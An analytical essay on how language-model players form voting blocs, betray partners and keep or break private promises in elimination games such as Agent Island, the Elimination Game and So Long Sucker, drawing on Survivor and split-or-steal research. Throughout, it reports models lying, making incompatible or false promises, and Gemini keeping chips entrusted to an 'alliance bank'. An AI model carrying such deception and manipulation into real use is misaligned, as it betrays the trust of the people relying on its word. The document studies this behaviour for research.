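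A bloc without a majority needs the outsiders to split their votes. In a seven-player game, a bloc of three faces four outsiders. If the outsiders split evenly between two bloc members, the bloc's target is eliminated 3–2–2. If only three outsiders vote for the same bloc member, the vote can tie 3–3. If all four do, that member is eliminated 4–3.

Outsiders who don't coordinate usually split their votes. If each of the four votes against one of the three bloc members at random, there are 3⁴ = 81 equally likely combinations. The bloc wins outright in the 54 where no member receives more than two votes, ties in 24, and loses in only 3. These odds overstate the outsiders' chances, because they assume that no outsider votes against another.

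That gives a small bloc a reason to influence outsiders it cannot recruit. DeepSeek R1 told its partner to make sure P3's vote "diverges", presumably so that P3 would vote for someone other than the player the remaining outsiders had chosen.

A bloc also gains power as other players leave:

| Players left | Votes needed for a majority | Share held by a bloc of three | Share held by a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
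| 7 | 4 | 43% | 29% |
| 6 | 4 | 50% | 33% |
| 5 | 3 | 60% | 40% |
| 4 | 3 | 75% | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 100% | 67% |

Three allies who survive the first two rounds of Agent Island therefore control the third and fourth rounds if they vote together. After that, only the three allies remain, and one of them must be eliminated.

A bloc can lose its majority quickly because each member who switches sides also adds a vote to the opposition. *Alliance Networks in Survivor*, a post on a Stanford class blog, describes a vote in the show's 29th season in which one alliance had seven members and the other had four. Jaclyn, one of the seven, resented how some of the men in her alliance treated her. She and her boyfriend Jon joined the other four, and together they voted out Josh, one of the strongest players in their former alliance, by six votes to five.

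Models sometimes appeal to the voter who could decide the outcome. In another of lechmazur's logs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet addressed P6 as "the deciding vote" and asked whether P6 wanted to face a united P3 and P4 alone in the last rounds.

On *Survivor*, contestants can find hidden immunity idols, which cancel the votes against whoever plays one. A large bloc that fears an idol may therefore split its votes between two outsiders. Eight players facing three can do this safely, because each group of four still outvotes the three. The two main benchmarks have no idols, so a bloc of models would only weaken itself by splitting.

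Designers can take away a small bloc's advantage by requiring a minimum share of the votes to remove a player. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a game that removes an agent only if enough votes converge on it. If the threshold were a majority, a bloc of three voters out of seven could not remove anyone on its own, even if the other four split their votes. The agents in that game also receive each other's messages a round late, so they can't use them to agree on a target for the current vote.

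### One game from first pact to final

The sample game Murphy published shows how a bloc can grow out of looser promises. In round 1, ZJLW accepted XTFR's no-vote pact and its plan to vote against the weakest pitch, and promised to "compare notes" after the pitches. The rules allow no private talk at that point, so the two could vote together only if they happened to judge the same pitch the weakest.

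They did, and WGWF left. QSZX and FDDZ had made their own pact in the same round. PXBB cast the only vote against FDDZ and later told FDDZ about it, but the two still reached an understanding in round 2 not to vote against each other.

Most of the ballots come from the players' pitches and rationales. FDDZ's round 2 vote was deduced from the vote count, and a dash marks a ballot missing from the published excerpts.

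| Round | XTFR | PXBB | ZJLW | QSZX | FDDZ | Who left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WGWF | FDDZ | WGWF | HQKM | – | WGWF |
| 2 | QSZX | QSZX | HQKM | HQKM | HQKM | HQKM |
| 3 | QSZX | QSZX | QSZX | XTFR | ZJLW | QSZX |
| 4 | FDDZ | FDDZ | – | out | – | FDDZ |
| 5 | ZJLW | ZJLW | – | out | out | ZJLW |

In round 2, the plan to vote against the weakest pitch stopped working. XTFR voted against QSZX and ZJLW voted against HQKM, which put the two partners on opposite sides of a 3–3 tie. They kept their pact not to vote against each other, but they didn't vote as a bloc that round.

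By round 3, XTFR had paired with ZJLW, and QSZX with FDDZ. PXBB and XTFR had agreed not to vote against each other, as had PXBB and QSZX. PXBB apparently also had a pact with ZJLW, and an understanding with FDDZ that may have lapsed. If each pair kept its own pact and agreed on a target, PXBB would decide the vote. It joined XTFR and ZJLW in voting against QSZX, who was eliminated with three votes.

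QSZX and FDDZ split their votes between XTFR and ZJLW, but even voting together they would have lost three to two. They needed PXBB or ZJLW to join them. FDDZ had talked privately with ZJLW that round but got no promise, so it voted against ZJLW.

XTFR and PXBB then both voted against FDDZ, who was eliminated. Their two votes out of four were enough for at least a tie, so ZJLW may not have joined them again. In round 5, XTFR and PXBB removed ZJLW, and the jury chose PXBB over XTFR. XTFR and PXBB had voted differently in round 1, but their partnership lasted longer than the pact XTFR and ZJLW made at the start.

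### How QSZX spotted the bloc

In round 3, PXBB and XTFR gave their pitches before QSZX. Both warned that they would treat "disclosure-policing", meaning a focus on who had made deals with whom, as a red flag, and PXBB said the two had agreed on this. QSZX correctly took the shared phrase as a sign of coordination, but saying so was itself disclosure-policing.

The rule was close to an unstated agreement to target QSZX. Both players had voted against QSZX in round 2, citing its interest in other players' deals, so they could easily guess that it would break the rule.

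All three players who voted QSZX out cited the accusation. XTFR and PXBB would probably have voted that way regardless. ZJLW's vote, which prevented a possible tie, is harder to explain because it had spared QSZX the round before. ZJLW called the accusation a "defensive pivot", which suggests that naming the bloc turned ZJLW against QSZX. But ZJLW also said it had already been leaning towards voting out QSZX rather than FDDZ, so it may have used the accusation to justify a choice it had already made.

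The accusation persuaded only FDDZ. In the next round, PXBB said it voted FDDZ out for arguing that "structurally indistinguishable pitches" were a sign of a bloc. The two players who complained about a bloc were eliminated one after the other.

An accusation against a bloc can work if enough outsiders hear it in time. In the Elimination Game, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wanted to target P2 because P2 had "openly revealed their alliance with P3". But QSZX made its accusation to four players, three of whom were about to vote together. The same speech would have had a better chance in round 1, when there were six listeners and alliances were looser.

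FDDZ also dated the bloc a round too early, since ZJLW hadn't voted against QSZX in round 2. The three votes that FDDZ took for a bloc came from XTFR, PXBB and HQKM. HQKM had its own reason to vote against QSZX, because QSZX had targeted it in both rounds.

### What counts as evidence of a bloc

Models in the Elimination Game look for blocs in private pairings, vote results and similar wording. Claude 3.7 Sonnet identified P7 and P2 as a possible bloc because they often paired up for private talks. When P3 left instead of P2, Claude concluded that P7 might have switched sides. It also noted that P4 and P1 used "very similar language".

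Similar language alone is poor evidence of a deal. In round 3 of Agent Island, four of the five pitches used the word "auditable", including QSZX's own. "Disclosure-policing" was a better clue because only PXBB and XTFR had used it, but XTFR seems to have spoken after PXBB and could have picked up the phrase from its pitch.

Models pick up each other's wording. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that consecutive messages between models share more words as a conversation continues, although their meanings don't become more alike. Models also copy people. In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins (2026) studied real conversations between users and ChatGPT in eight languages and found that the model moved much too far towards the user's style, while people adapted to the model about as much as they do to each other. Two players who use the same phrases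 may therefore have talked, or one may have just read the other's pitch.

Players can also vote alike without coordinating. If they each vote against the weakest pitch, they will often choose the same target, especially if they judge pitches similarly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, and that the overlap is greater for accurate models and for models from the same developer. Models from different companies also make similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, though some of the answers may have been in their training data. If judgements of pitches are similarly correlated, the strongest models in a game could look like a bloc without having communicated. Players might also vote alike because they prefer models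 from their own provider, as Murphy found among jurors.

No-vote pacts also make matching votes more likely. If two of the n remaining players vote at random, the chance that they choose the same target is (n − 2)/(n − 1)². If they agree not to vote for each other but otherwise vote at random, the chance rises to 1/(n − 2).

XTFR and PXBB voted alike in rounds 2 to 5, with six, five, four and three players left. For two random voters, the chance of this is

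4/25 × 3/16 × 2/9 × 1/4 = 1/600.

For two players with nothing more than a no-vote pact, it is

1/4 × 1/3 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/24.

Much of the apparent coordination could therefore come from the pact alone. The last round adds no evidence, because two players who spare each other in a group of three have only one target left. A 1 in 24 chance isn't very small for a pair that we picked after seeing how it voted, and similar taste would raise it.

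PXBB's admission is better evidence than the ballots. It had agreed with XTFR on a rule that clearly singled out one player, and both voted against that player. Most of PXBB's pacts may have been "guardrails", as it claimed, but QSZX's description was more accurate for at least round 3.

### Comparing players who talked with players who didn't

A better test would measure, across many games, whether private talk makes two players more likely to vote alike. For each round, researchers would record whether each pair of voters had talked privately and whether they voted against the same player.

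Round 3 of the sample game has ten pairs of players and five sidebars, four of which we can identify from the pitches and rationales. XTFR talked with ZJLW and PXBB, and voted with both. PXBB talked with QSZX, and FDDZ with ZJLW, but neither pair voted alike. So two of the four pairs known to have talked voted alike, compared with one of the other six (PXBB and ZJLW). QSZX chose the fifth sidebar, and since nobody voted with QSZX, counting it would still leave a higher rate of matching votes among pairs that talked.

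One round is weak evidence, but each game of Agent Island contains 55 such pairs (21 + 15 + 10 + 6 + 3), or about 55,000 across Murphy's 999 games. Murphy leaves for later work the question of whether "clusters of collaborating models" emerge, and this comparison would be a good way to start answering it.

To test whether talking leads players to vote together, researchers should leave out the three-player round and, in earlier rounds, compare players who talked and spared each other with players who spared each other without talking. They should make the comparison within each round, so that many players voting against one target doesn't count as many separate agreements. They could also compare the same two models in games where they talked and games where they didn't, since models with similar training may vote alike anyway.

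*NomicLaw* (2025) measured vote switching and bloc cohesion in a game where models propose rules and vote on them. Voters changed their vote between consecutive rounds 72% of the time in groups of different models and 43% of the time in groups of identical models. Yet the paper also reports strong bloc cohesion in the mixed groups. In an elimination game, voters have to change targets whenever their last one leaves, so the switching rate is a poor measure of bloc cohesion. It makes more sense to measure how often the same players switch together.

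*Elimination Game*, an online viewer for lechmazur's logs, lets readers inspect one game at a time, with alliances, conversations and votes drawn as lines of different colours. Readers can use it to find a suspected bloc quickly, but not to show that conversation caused the bloc to form.

The hardest problem is that players choose whom to talk to. XTFR may have talked to PXBB because both already wanted QSZX out. Assigning sidebars at random or replaying votes with a conversation removed would solve this.

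He and colleagues took a step in this direction by replaying *Survivor* without discussion, and votes became more scattered. But removing discussion also removed the players' chance to reason in writing before they voted. In Werewolf, the researchers separated these two effects by adding a version in which players reasoned privately instead of talking to each other. The werewolves won 56% of games with discussion, 73% with neither and 69% with private reasoning alone, so most of the villagers' benefit from discussion came from what other players told them. The researchers didn't run the private-reasoning version for *Survivor*.

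Researchers could apply the same idea to a single pair in Agent Island by deleting the round 3 sidebar between XTFR and PXBB, giving each a private turn to think instead, and rerunning the pitches and votes many times. If both still voted against QSZX as often as they do with the sidebar, they didn't need that conversation to vote together.

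## When players turn on their bloc partners

Only one member of a voting bloc can win. A bloc of b players in a field of m has m − b outsiders to vote out, so it can stay intact for at most m − b eliminations. After that, its members can only vote against each other.

If a bloc of four controls every vote in the eight-player Elimination Game, the four outsiders leave in the first four rounds. Two bloc members must then leave before the final. The members cast four ballots against each other in round 5 and three in round 6, and all seven are forced betrayals. A vote against a partner in rounds 1 to 4 would be an optional betrayal.

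Optional betrayals are better evidence of a model's choices than forced ones. But a forced betrayal can still show which partner the voter would rather lose, because each member has three partners to choose from in round 5.

The number of finalists also affects whether bloc partners must turn on each other. With two finalists, a bloc of four must remove two of its own members, a trio must remove one, and a pair can stay loyal until the jury vote. With three finalists, as in many *Survivor* seasons, a trio can also stay loyal until then.

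### When the fourth member should defect

Suppose Dee belongs to this bloc of four and knows that her three partners will vote her out as soon as the outsiders are gone. If she stays loyal, she finishes fourth. To avoid that, she has to change sides while she and the outsiders can still outvote her partners.

| Players left | Votes of Dee and the outsiders | Votes of her partners | If Dee changes sides |
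|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 3 | Her new side wins |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | Her new side wins |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | Tie |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | Her partners win |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | Her partners win |

Her last good chance comes with seven players left, right after the first outsider is eliminated. If she waits until her partners turn on her, she is three rounds too late. In general, one defector can beat a bloc of b players only while more than 2b − 2 players are left.

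The tie with six left is worse for Dee than it looks, because it is more likely to remove an outsider the bloc has already targeted than one of Dee's partners. The four untied players would split two against two in the Elimination Game's second vote, so the running vote total would decide. In one of lechmazur's logs, DeepSeek R1 was in a bloc at this stage. It told a partner that they had to "maintain our 4-2 majority" and asked whether there was "any hesitation".

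Dee also needs a better deal from the outsiders. If she joins three of them, she is in a new bloc of four and could be its fourth member as well. Suppose all the players are equally strong, and s is the probability that the outsiders vote with her and then treat her as an equal. Her chance of winning if she defects is s/4, assuming that she has no chance if the plan fails. Let q be the probability that her old partners would drop her first. If she stays and they drop someone else first, she is one of three equal players, so her chance of winning is (1 − q)/3. She should defect if

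s/4 > (1 − q)/3, which means q > 1 − 3s/4.

If Dee fully trusts the outsiders, she should defect once q is above 25%, which would be her chance of being eliminated first if her partners chose at random. If she gives the outsiders only a 60% chance of keeping their word, she should defect only if q is above 55%.

So a bloc has a reason to hide its internal ranking, and outsiders have a reason to talk about it. In the logs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as an outsider, told P4 that in P4's trio with P5 and P8, "someone becomes expendable once I'm gone". It also said of a four-player alliance, "Someone must be fourth in that hierarchy."

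Dee's partners may expect her to defect, but they can't easily prevent it. If they vote her out with eight players left, the three of them face four outsiders in the next round. They would do better to persuade her that she isn't fourth.

### Coalitions that can stop

In a 2008 article, *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled a similar problem for juntas and ruling cliques. Nobody in their model can make a binding promise to spare an ally later. Any group with more than half of the power can remove everyone else and share the spoils. A coalition is self-enforcing if it contains no smaller self-enforcing group that is strong enough to remove the rest.

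Suppose three people have power 3, 4 and 5. Any two of them could remove the third, but the stronger of the two would then remove the weaker. So the weaker member of each pair refuses to join, and all three stay.

Suppose a fourth person joins with power 10. The original three are each weaker but have 12 between them, so they can remove the newcomer and stop there. The newcomer can't prevent this by offering one of them a partnership, because the newcomer would be able to remove that partner afterwards.

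Players in an elimination game can't stop like this because someone must leave every round, so no bloc of two or more is self-enforcing in the long run. But the same reasoning applies to players like Ada in the earlier example, who needed the stronger Zoe to survive the first vote.

Dead Last is closer to the theory, because its last three players can share the points and a trio never has to vote against its own members. If models reason backwards from the ending, they should commit fewer optional betrayals within trios in Dead Last than in He and colleagues' *Survivor*, where only one player wins. The researchers ran the same kinds of model in both games, so they may be able to test this with their logs.

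### Why a bloc might hold

People often don't reason backwards as far as they should in theory. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to end the game by taking the larger share of a growing pot. On the last turn, taking earns more than passing. The other player should therefore take one turn earlier, and so on back to the first turn. In experiments, relatively few people take on the first turn, so players earn more than they would if everyone did. Members of a bloc may likewise stay loyal because each outsider's elimination brings all of them closer to the final.

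A jury gives them another reason to stay loyal. Suppose jurors would resent Dee's defection, lowering her chance of winning in the new bloc from 25% to 15%. Even if she fully trusts the outsiders, she should then defect only if q is above 55%. Jurors in the Elimination Game do seem to care about disloyalty. In lechmazur's summary, they voted against Llama 3.3 70B for play they saw as "self-serving and cutthroat", and DeepSeek R1 accused a fellow finalist of "fracturing alliances when convenient".

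But a player who is certain to finish fourth gains nothing from the jury's goodwill, so fear of losing jury votes should mostly restrain bloc members who expect to reach the final. Those members also have the least reason to defect.

Fear of revenge, by contrast, is strongest early in the game. If Dee's attempt fails with seven players left, the partner she voted against has several more rounds to get even, but with three left there is hardly any time. So the threat of revenge discourages betrayal in the rounds when Dee's defection is most likely to succeed.

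Evidence on whether models look ahead to the end of a game is limited and indirect. 404 Media's *Gemini Is Strict and Punitive While ChatGPT Is Catastrophically Cooperative, Researchers Say* describes repeated games in which models could cooperate or defect. OpenAI's models gave less weight to the length of the game as the end became more likely, although a player who reasons backwards should give it more. In a final contest with elimination rounds, Gemini came first and OpenAI's models last. In Agent Island, however, OpenAI's models lead. Another important difference is that players in Agent Island need other players' votes to remove anyone.

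### The buddy betrayal rate

For the Elimination Game, lechmazur's "buddy betrayal" rate measures how often each model votes against a private chat partner. A second chart counts the same votes by victim. Both are hard to interpret because a random vote becomes more likely to hit a partner as the game goes on, and neither chart breaks the rate down by round.

With n players left, a player who has one partner and votes at random against another player has a 1/(n − 1) chance of voting against that partner. The chance is one in seven with eight players and one in two with three. It is much higher if players can have several partners in a round. The published rules don't specify whether the pairs change between the three private exchanges, or whether partners from earlier rounds count towards the rate.

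The table shows how often a player voting at random would vote against a partner from the current round. The Agent Island figure assumes that players pick their sidebar partners at random.

| Players left | Elimination Game, one partner | Elimination Game, up to three partners | Agent Island |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 43% | – |
| 7 | 17% | 50% | 31% |
| 6 | 20% | 60% | 36% |
| 5 | 25% | 75% | 44% |
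| 4 | 33% | 100% | 56% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 75% |

The raw rate of votes against partners will therefore tend to rise towards the end even if no model plans a betrayal. It also makes models that survive longer look more treacherous. For example, a model that votes at random and has one partner in every round would vote against a partner 17% of the time if it always left in round 3, but 27% of the time if it always reached the final.

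To correct for this, researchers can add up the chance of hitting a partner over all of a model's ballots and compare the total with the number of votes it actually cast against partners. Suppose one model casts 100 votes with eight players left and 100 with three left. Chance predicts about 64 votes against partners. If the model casts 50, its raw rate is 25%, which is lower than chance predicts. Another model might cast all 200 of its votes with eight players left, when chance predicts about 29 against partners. If it casts 40, it votes against partners more often than chance predicts, even though its raw rate of 20% is lower than the first model's.

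Random voting is still a crude baseline, because players often vote for the same target. If five of the six other voters choose P3, its partner may join them to be safe. A better baseline would be how often the other players vote against P3 in the same round. Players also choose whom to talk to, so we should expect them to vote against partners less often than chance even if the conversation makes no difference.

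A more basic problem is that a chat partner may not be an ally. Claude 3.7 Sonnet turned down one partner by saying "I'm sticking with P7", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet told another, "P1 and I have our alliance, but you're not part of it." A vote against either partner would count as a buddy betrayal, although neither model had agreed to work with that partner. The rate can also undercount real betrayals, because only two members of a trio can talk in a pair at any one time, so a vote against the third might not count.

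Some of the logged messages look like optional betrayals. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet told one player that it and P2 had "been aligned from the start", warned that their alliance would put the player at risk in the final three, and suggested voting against P2 instead of P6. This betrayal seems optional because at least four players must have been left and P6 was available as a target.

In another log, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking pleaded with P1 that they had been "a strong alliance of four since round 1". The quote alone doesn't show whether the votes against it were forced because only those four players were left, or whether the alliance could have voted against a fifth player instead.

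Some apparent betrayals may also be mistakes by confused models. Several models lost track of who was still playing, and GPT-4.5 had to remind P7 that the two of them were partners.

A useful recount of the public logs would identify who had agreed to what, then count betrayals separately for each number of players left. A player who has a pact with only one opponent can avoid voting against that partner even when three players are left.

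### So Long Sucker

In 1950, the game theorists Mel Hausner, John Nash, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik invented a board game in which players need allies but only one can win. Its players also have to decide when to turn on a partner, although it isn't an elimination game in the sense used here because nobody votes.

De Carufel and Jerade (2024) set out the rules in *So Long Sucker*. Each of the four players starts with chips of one color, seven in the original version. On a turn, a player adds a chip to a pile or starts a new one, then usually chooses who moves next from the players whose color isn't in that pile. When a chip lands on another of the same color, the owner of that color captures the pile, has to discard at least one of its chips, and moves next. Players can keep captured chips of other colors to use or give away. A player who has to move but has no chips is out, unless someone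 donates one.

De Carufel and Jerade give an example of a deal. Yellow is running low on chips, so Red proposes that Yellow play a blue chip on an empty pile and let Red move next. Red can then capture another pile and give Yellow back the yellow chip in it. Red needs Yellow's help to make the capture, but Yellow has to help first, and the rules don't stop Red from keeping the chip.

If Red did keep it, everyone would see. Unlike a voter with a secret ballot, a player who betrays a partner in So Long Sucker can't deny it.

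*We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* (2026) reports 162 games of So Long Sucker from January 2026. The players were Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B. In 146 games they played each other, and in the other 16 Gemini played against three copies of itself. The number of chips made a large difference to who won. These are the win rates from a follow-up with the same main title:

| Model | 3 chips each | 5 chips each | 7 chips each |
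|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9% | 40% | 70% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 67% | 40% | 20% |
| Kimi K2 | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Qwen3 32B | 19% | 15% | 0% |

In the January article, Gemini won 90% of the seven-chip games and GPT-OSS won 10%. All the seven-chip percentages are multiples of ten, so they could come from as few as ten games. Gemini probably does better in long games, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

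In several games, Gemini offered to hold other players' chips "for safekeeping" in what it called an "alliance bank" and promised to return them later. It then announced that the bank was closed and kept the chips. In one game it did this just before it won.

Gemini also planned some betrayals before the alliance existed. It wrote in its private notes that it should "ally with Blue to eliminate Yellow, then betray Blue", while publicly inviting Yellow to cooperate. This is evidence that Gemini looked ahead, but such a plan is ordinary in a game with a single winner. We would need to know whether Gemini meant to betray Blue while a fourth player was still in the game before calling that betrayal optional.

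When four copies of Gemini played each other, they never mentioned the alliance bank, which came up 23 times in the games against other models. They talked about taking turns instead, mentioning "rotation" 377 times, compared with 12 in the games against other models. The January article concludes that Gemini cooperates with players it expects to reciprocate and exploits weaker ones.

That may be right, and the difference in talk about rotation is large. The missing bank is weaker evidence, because a single scam takes several messages and the 23 mentions may come from only a few games. The article also points out that the four copies each won about a quarter of their games, but identical players would win equally often however badly they treated each other. Each game still had only one winner, so the turn-taking must have broken down. It would be useful to know how many players were left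 when it did.

The follow-up also covers 605 games in which one person played against three models, and a few of the models were not among the original four. The humans won 88% of these games and were eliminated first in 3.5%. After a capture, the models attacked other models 86% of the time. Choosing at random among three opponents would have given 67%, though the choice depends on whose chips are in the pile. The models mostly weakened each other instead of forming a bloc against the strongest player.

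### How alliances on *Survivor* end

*Survivor* researchers haven't published betrayal rates by round either, but they have counted votes within alliances. In *Dynamic Competition Networks*, Bonato, Eikmeier and colleagues (2018) divided the number of votes that alliance members cast against each other by the number of pairs in the alliance. They expected this ratio to be low for strong alliances.

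Members of the alliance that dominated the first season cast an average of 1.5 votes against each other per pair. The four members, Hatch, Boesch, Hawk and Wiglesworth, make six pairs, so they cast nine such votes. All nine may have been forced rather than disloyal, because these four were also the last four players. They cast four of the votes in the 2–2 tie between Hawk and Hatch, then voted again, and cast up to three more with three players left.

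In the season filmed in China, the three finalists, Todd (the winner), Amanda and Courtney, never voted against each other. They may have been more loyal than Hatch's alliance, but staying loyal was also easier for them because their season had three finalists and his had two. Denise, who came from the same original tribe, finished fourth. She received only three votes all season, and three other players were left when she went out.

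Bonato and colleagues add up votes over a whole season, so their measure has the same flaw as the buddy betrayal rate. An alliance that reaches the end intact will look less loyal than one that loses most of its members early.

Jaclyn and Jon's vote to leave an alliance of seven and join the four outsiders is a clearer case of optional betrayal. If Jaclyn had defected alone, her old alliance would still have won by six votes to five, so she needed to bring someone with her. *Alliance Networks in Survivor* argues that she could do this only because that season's contestants played alongside loved ones. Besides her resentment, she had a good strategic reason to leave. After removing the four outsiders, the alliance would have had to eliminate most of its own members before the final.

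## Whether private promises match the ballots

The buddy betrayal rate counts every vote against a chat partner, even if the voter never promised that partner anything. To find out whether models keep their word, researchers need to know what each player promised and which ballots would break the promise.

### Three promises about votes

| Promise | Ballot that breaks it | Example |
|---|---|---|
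| Not to vote against a player | A vote against that player while the pact lasts | ZJLW to XTFR: "no votes on each other this round" |
| To vote against a named target | A vote against anyone else | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: "I'm locked in on voting P4 out" |
| To reach the final together | A vote against the partner in any round before the final | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: "I'm committed to our final two" |

Some of these promises restrict the voter much more than others. With seven players left, a voter has six possible targets. A promise not to vote against a particular player rules out one, while a promise to vote against a named target rules out five. A promise to reach the final together rules out only the partner, but in every round until the final. With three players left, the differences disappear, because a voter who spares one opponent has to vote against the other.

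It is often unclear how long a promise lasts. ZJLW's first pact with XTFR covered only one round. By round 3 of the same game, FDDZ was unsure whether its round 2 understanding with PXBB still applied, but FDDZ voted against ZJLW, so the question didn't matter. A sensible rule is to test a promise only against the next ballot unless the players agreed on a longer period.

Some bargains cover more than the voter's own ballot. In one of lechmazur's logs, Gemini 2.0 Flash offered to vote against P8 if P1 would tell the jury that Gemini was the "mastermind" behind an earlier elimination. A reader can check Gemini's half of the bargain against the ballots, but needs P1's speech to the jury to check the other half. In another log, Gemini 2.0 Pro said it would vote against P8 and that "P1 votes whoever I tell him to". The remark about P1 is a forecast, so Gemini wouldn't have broken its word if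 P1 had voted differently.

### Lies, changes of mind and mistakes

A promise is false when made if the speaker already intends to vote differently. The ballot alone can't show this intention, so the evidence has to come from the speaker's private reasoning or its messages to someone else. QwQ-32B, for example, proposed a plan to vote against P8 and "Mislead others by signaling P3 focus". If it then promised another player a vote against P3, that promise would have been false when made.

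A player can easily promise a place in the final two to too many people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet warned P5 that P6 had offered to take Claude to the final two and eliminate P5, and added, "I think they're playing both of us." Claude wanted P5's help, so it may have invented the offer, but P6's messages in the full log would show whether it did. Gemini 2.0 Pro told P7 that voting out P8 was the only way to guarantee that "*our* alliance makes final two". The alliance seems to have had three members, including P6, so they could not all have reached the final two.

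A player may make incompatible promises on the chance that one of its partners is eliminated before it has to choose between them, so it isn't necessarily lying to any particular partner.

In other cases, the speaker probably meant the promise and later changed its mind. Llama 3.3 70B voted against P2 because "our alliance has run its course". Claude 3.7 Sonnet decided not to tell P4 about its "shift away from our original alliance", since honesty "could backfire". Claude's original promise may have been sincere, but any assurance of loyalty it gave P4 after that would be a lie. Mistral Large 2 openly told P7 that it would rather work with P6 "to eliminate you instead", and ended with "Sorry, P7." A player who withdraws a promise before the vote hasn't broken it, though Mistral oddly seems to invite P7 to join the vote against P7.

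The order of play affects how suspicious a mismatch between promise and ballot should look. In Agent Island, the pitches come after the deals and may give players a good reason to reconsider. In the Elimination Game, players learn nothing new between promising and voting except what other partners tell them in private.

Finally, some promises are mistakes, because players in the Elimination Game sometimes name a target who has already been eliminated. DeepSeek R1 caught itself doing this ("Wait, P2 was eliminated last round"), and Gemini 2.0 Pro corrected P4 for the same mistake. When P7 proposed targeting P4 after P4 had left, Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggested that P7 might be "confused or playing both sides". Confusion is much more likely, because a liar gains little by naming a target nobody can vote for. Players cannot keep such a promise, so researchers should record it as untestable.

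### Promises with an escape clause

Players in Agent Island often attach exceptions to their pacts. In round 3 of Murphy's sample game, XTFR renewed its no-vote pacts with ZJLW and PXBB, "with explicit carve-outs for disqualifying behavior (evasion/contradiction/chaos)". A hostile listener could call something in almost any pitch evasive, so XTFR could describe nearly any later vote as consistent with its pacts.

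Even so, XTFR's vote against ZJLW in round 5 doesn't fit the exception. The exception covered evasion, contradiction and chaos, but XTFR had only found ZJLW's last pitch slightly weaker than PXBB's. XTFR nevertheless told the jury that it had "always kept a carve-out for disqualifying behavior", which stretched an exception for misconduct to cover a slightly weaker pitch. If both pacts still applied, XTFR could have told the jury instead that the betrayal was forced.

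PXBB's vote in round 3 looks like a plainer breach. PXBB voted against QSZX despite their no-vote pact, even though it had three other possible targets. In its rationale, PXBB criticized QSZX's pitch at length but didn't mention the pact. PXBB later told the jury that it had worked with FDDZ under "clear rubric carve-outs", so it may have made a similar exception with QSZX, but QSZX's account of the pact includes no such exception.

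### Promises on *Golden Balls*

Research on people suggests that an exception of this kind is a warning sign. On *Golden Balls*, a British television game that ran from 2007 to 2009, four contestants voted out two of the group. The two finalists then each secretly chose to "split" or "steal" a jackpot that averaged over $20,000. If both chose split, they shared the money. If only one chose steal, that player took everything, and if both chose steal, they got nothing. Before choosing, they talked and could promise anything.

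*Split or Steal?* (van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2012) studied 574 finalists, of whom 53% chose to split. Finalists who explicitly promised to split were about 31 percentage points more likely to do so, after adjustment for age, sex, jackpot size and other factors, and no other variable predicted the choice as reliably.

About 53% of the finalists explicitly promised to split the money. Roughly 68% of them did, compared with 37% of those who made no such promise, if the gap between the two groups is the same without the adjustments. So an explicit promise helped predict who would split, but about a third of the finalists who made one still tried to take all the money.

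The researchers counted saying "yes" to a direct question about splitting as a promise, but not "you can trust me" or "I want us to split". By this strict standard, many of the models' friendlier messages aren't promises. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, told one ally, "I'd prefer us as the final two if possible", which states a preference without committing to it.

*Malleable Lies* (Turmunkh, van den Assem and van Dolder, 2019) looks more closely at such statements, again using a television game with a split-or-steal choice. It sorts them by whether they are explicit and whether they carry a condition. People who made implicit or conditional statements were less likely to cooperate. The proposed explanation is that people dislike lying, so those who plan to steal choose words that they can later defend as true. The models' messages fit the same four categories:

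| | No condition | With a condition |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: "I'm locked in on voting P4 out" | Gemini 2.0 Flash: "I'll vote P8 if you promise to tell the jury" |
| Implicit | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: "Our alliance is unbreakable" | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: "I'd prefer us as the final two if possible" |

Models may lack the human dislike of lying, and a model may add conditions only because it has learned to write cautiously. If so, a conditional promise from a model would be no less reliable than a plain one. Researchers could test this by comparing how often ballots match conditional promises with how often they match plain ones.

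Whether anyone asked for the promise may matter too. On a similar Dutch show, Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2010) found that voluntary promises were associated with cooperation, but promises the host elicited were not. Models often press each other for commitments. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for instance, demanded that P5 answer "Yes/No on targeting P6?" A "yes" may be a less reliable sign of P5's vote than an unprompted offer.

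None of this shows that promising makes people more honest, since those who already intend to split may be more willing to promise it. *The Effects of Non-Binding Promises on Sequential Cooperation* (Casal, Mittone and Ploner, 2026) offers better causal evidence. In a five-player version of the centipede game with real payments, cooperation was substantially higher when players had to make a free, non-binding promise than when they could not communicate.

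We can't use *Golden Balls* to check whether people keep promises about elimination votes, because the ballots were anonymous and the researchers inferred many of them from what contestants said before voting. Checking those statements against the inferred ballots would be circular. Language-model logs don't have this problem because the software records the ballots separately from what the models say.

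### Measuring the gap

Researchers first need to extract the promises from the private messages and note who made each one, to whom, in which round and with what exceptions. Public statements are a poor substitute because players can hide their alliances in public. In a message that Anand quotes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet planned to keep an alliance strong in private and wrote, "we'll appear distant publicly". A language model could do most of the extraction, and people could check a sample of its work with the *Elimination Game* viewer.

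The next step is to match each promise to the ballot that shows whether the player kept it. If a player changes its promise to the same partner during a round, only the last version should count. Promises to follow a rule need separate treatment because two players can vote differently and each claim to have followed it. For example, XTFR and ZJLW agreed to vote against the weakest pitch, then chose different targets in round 2.

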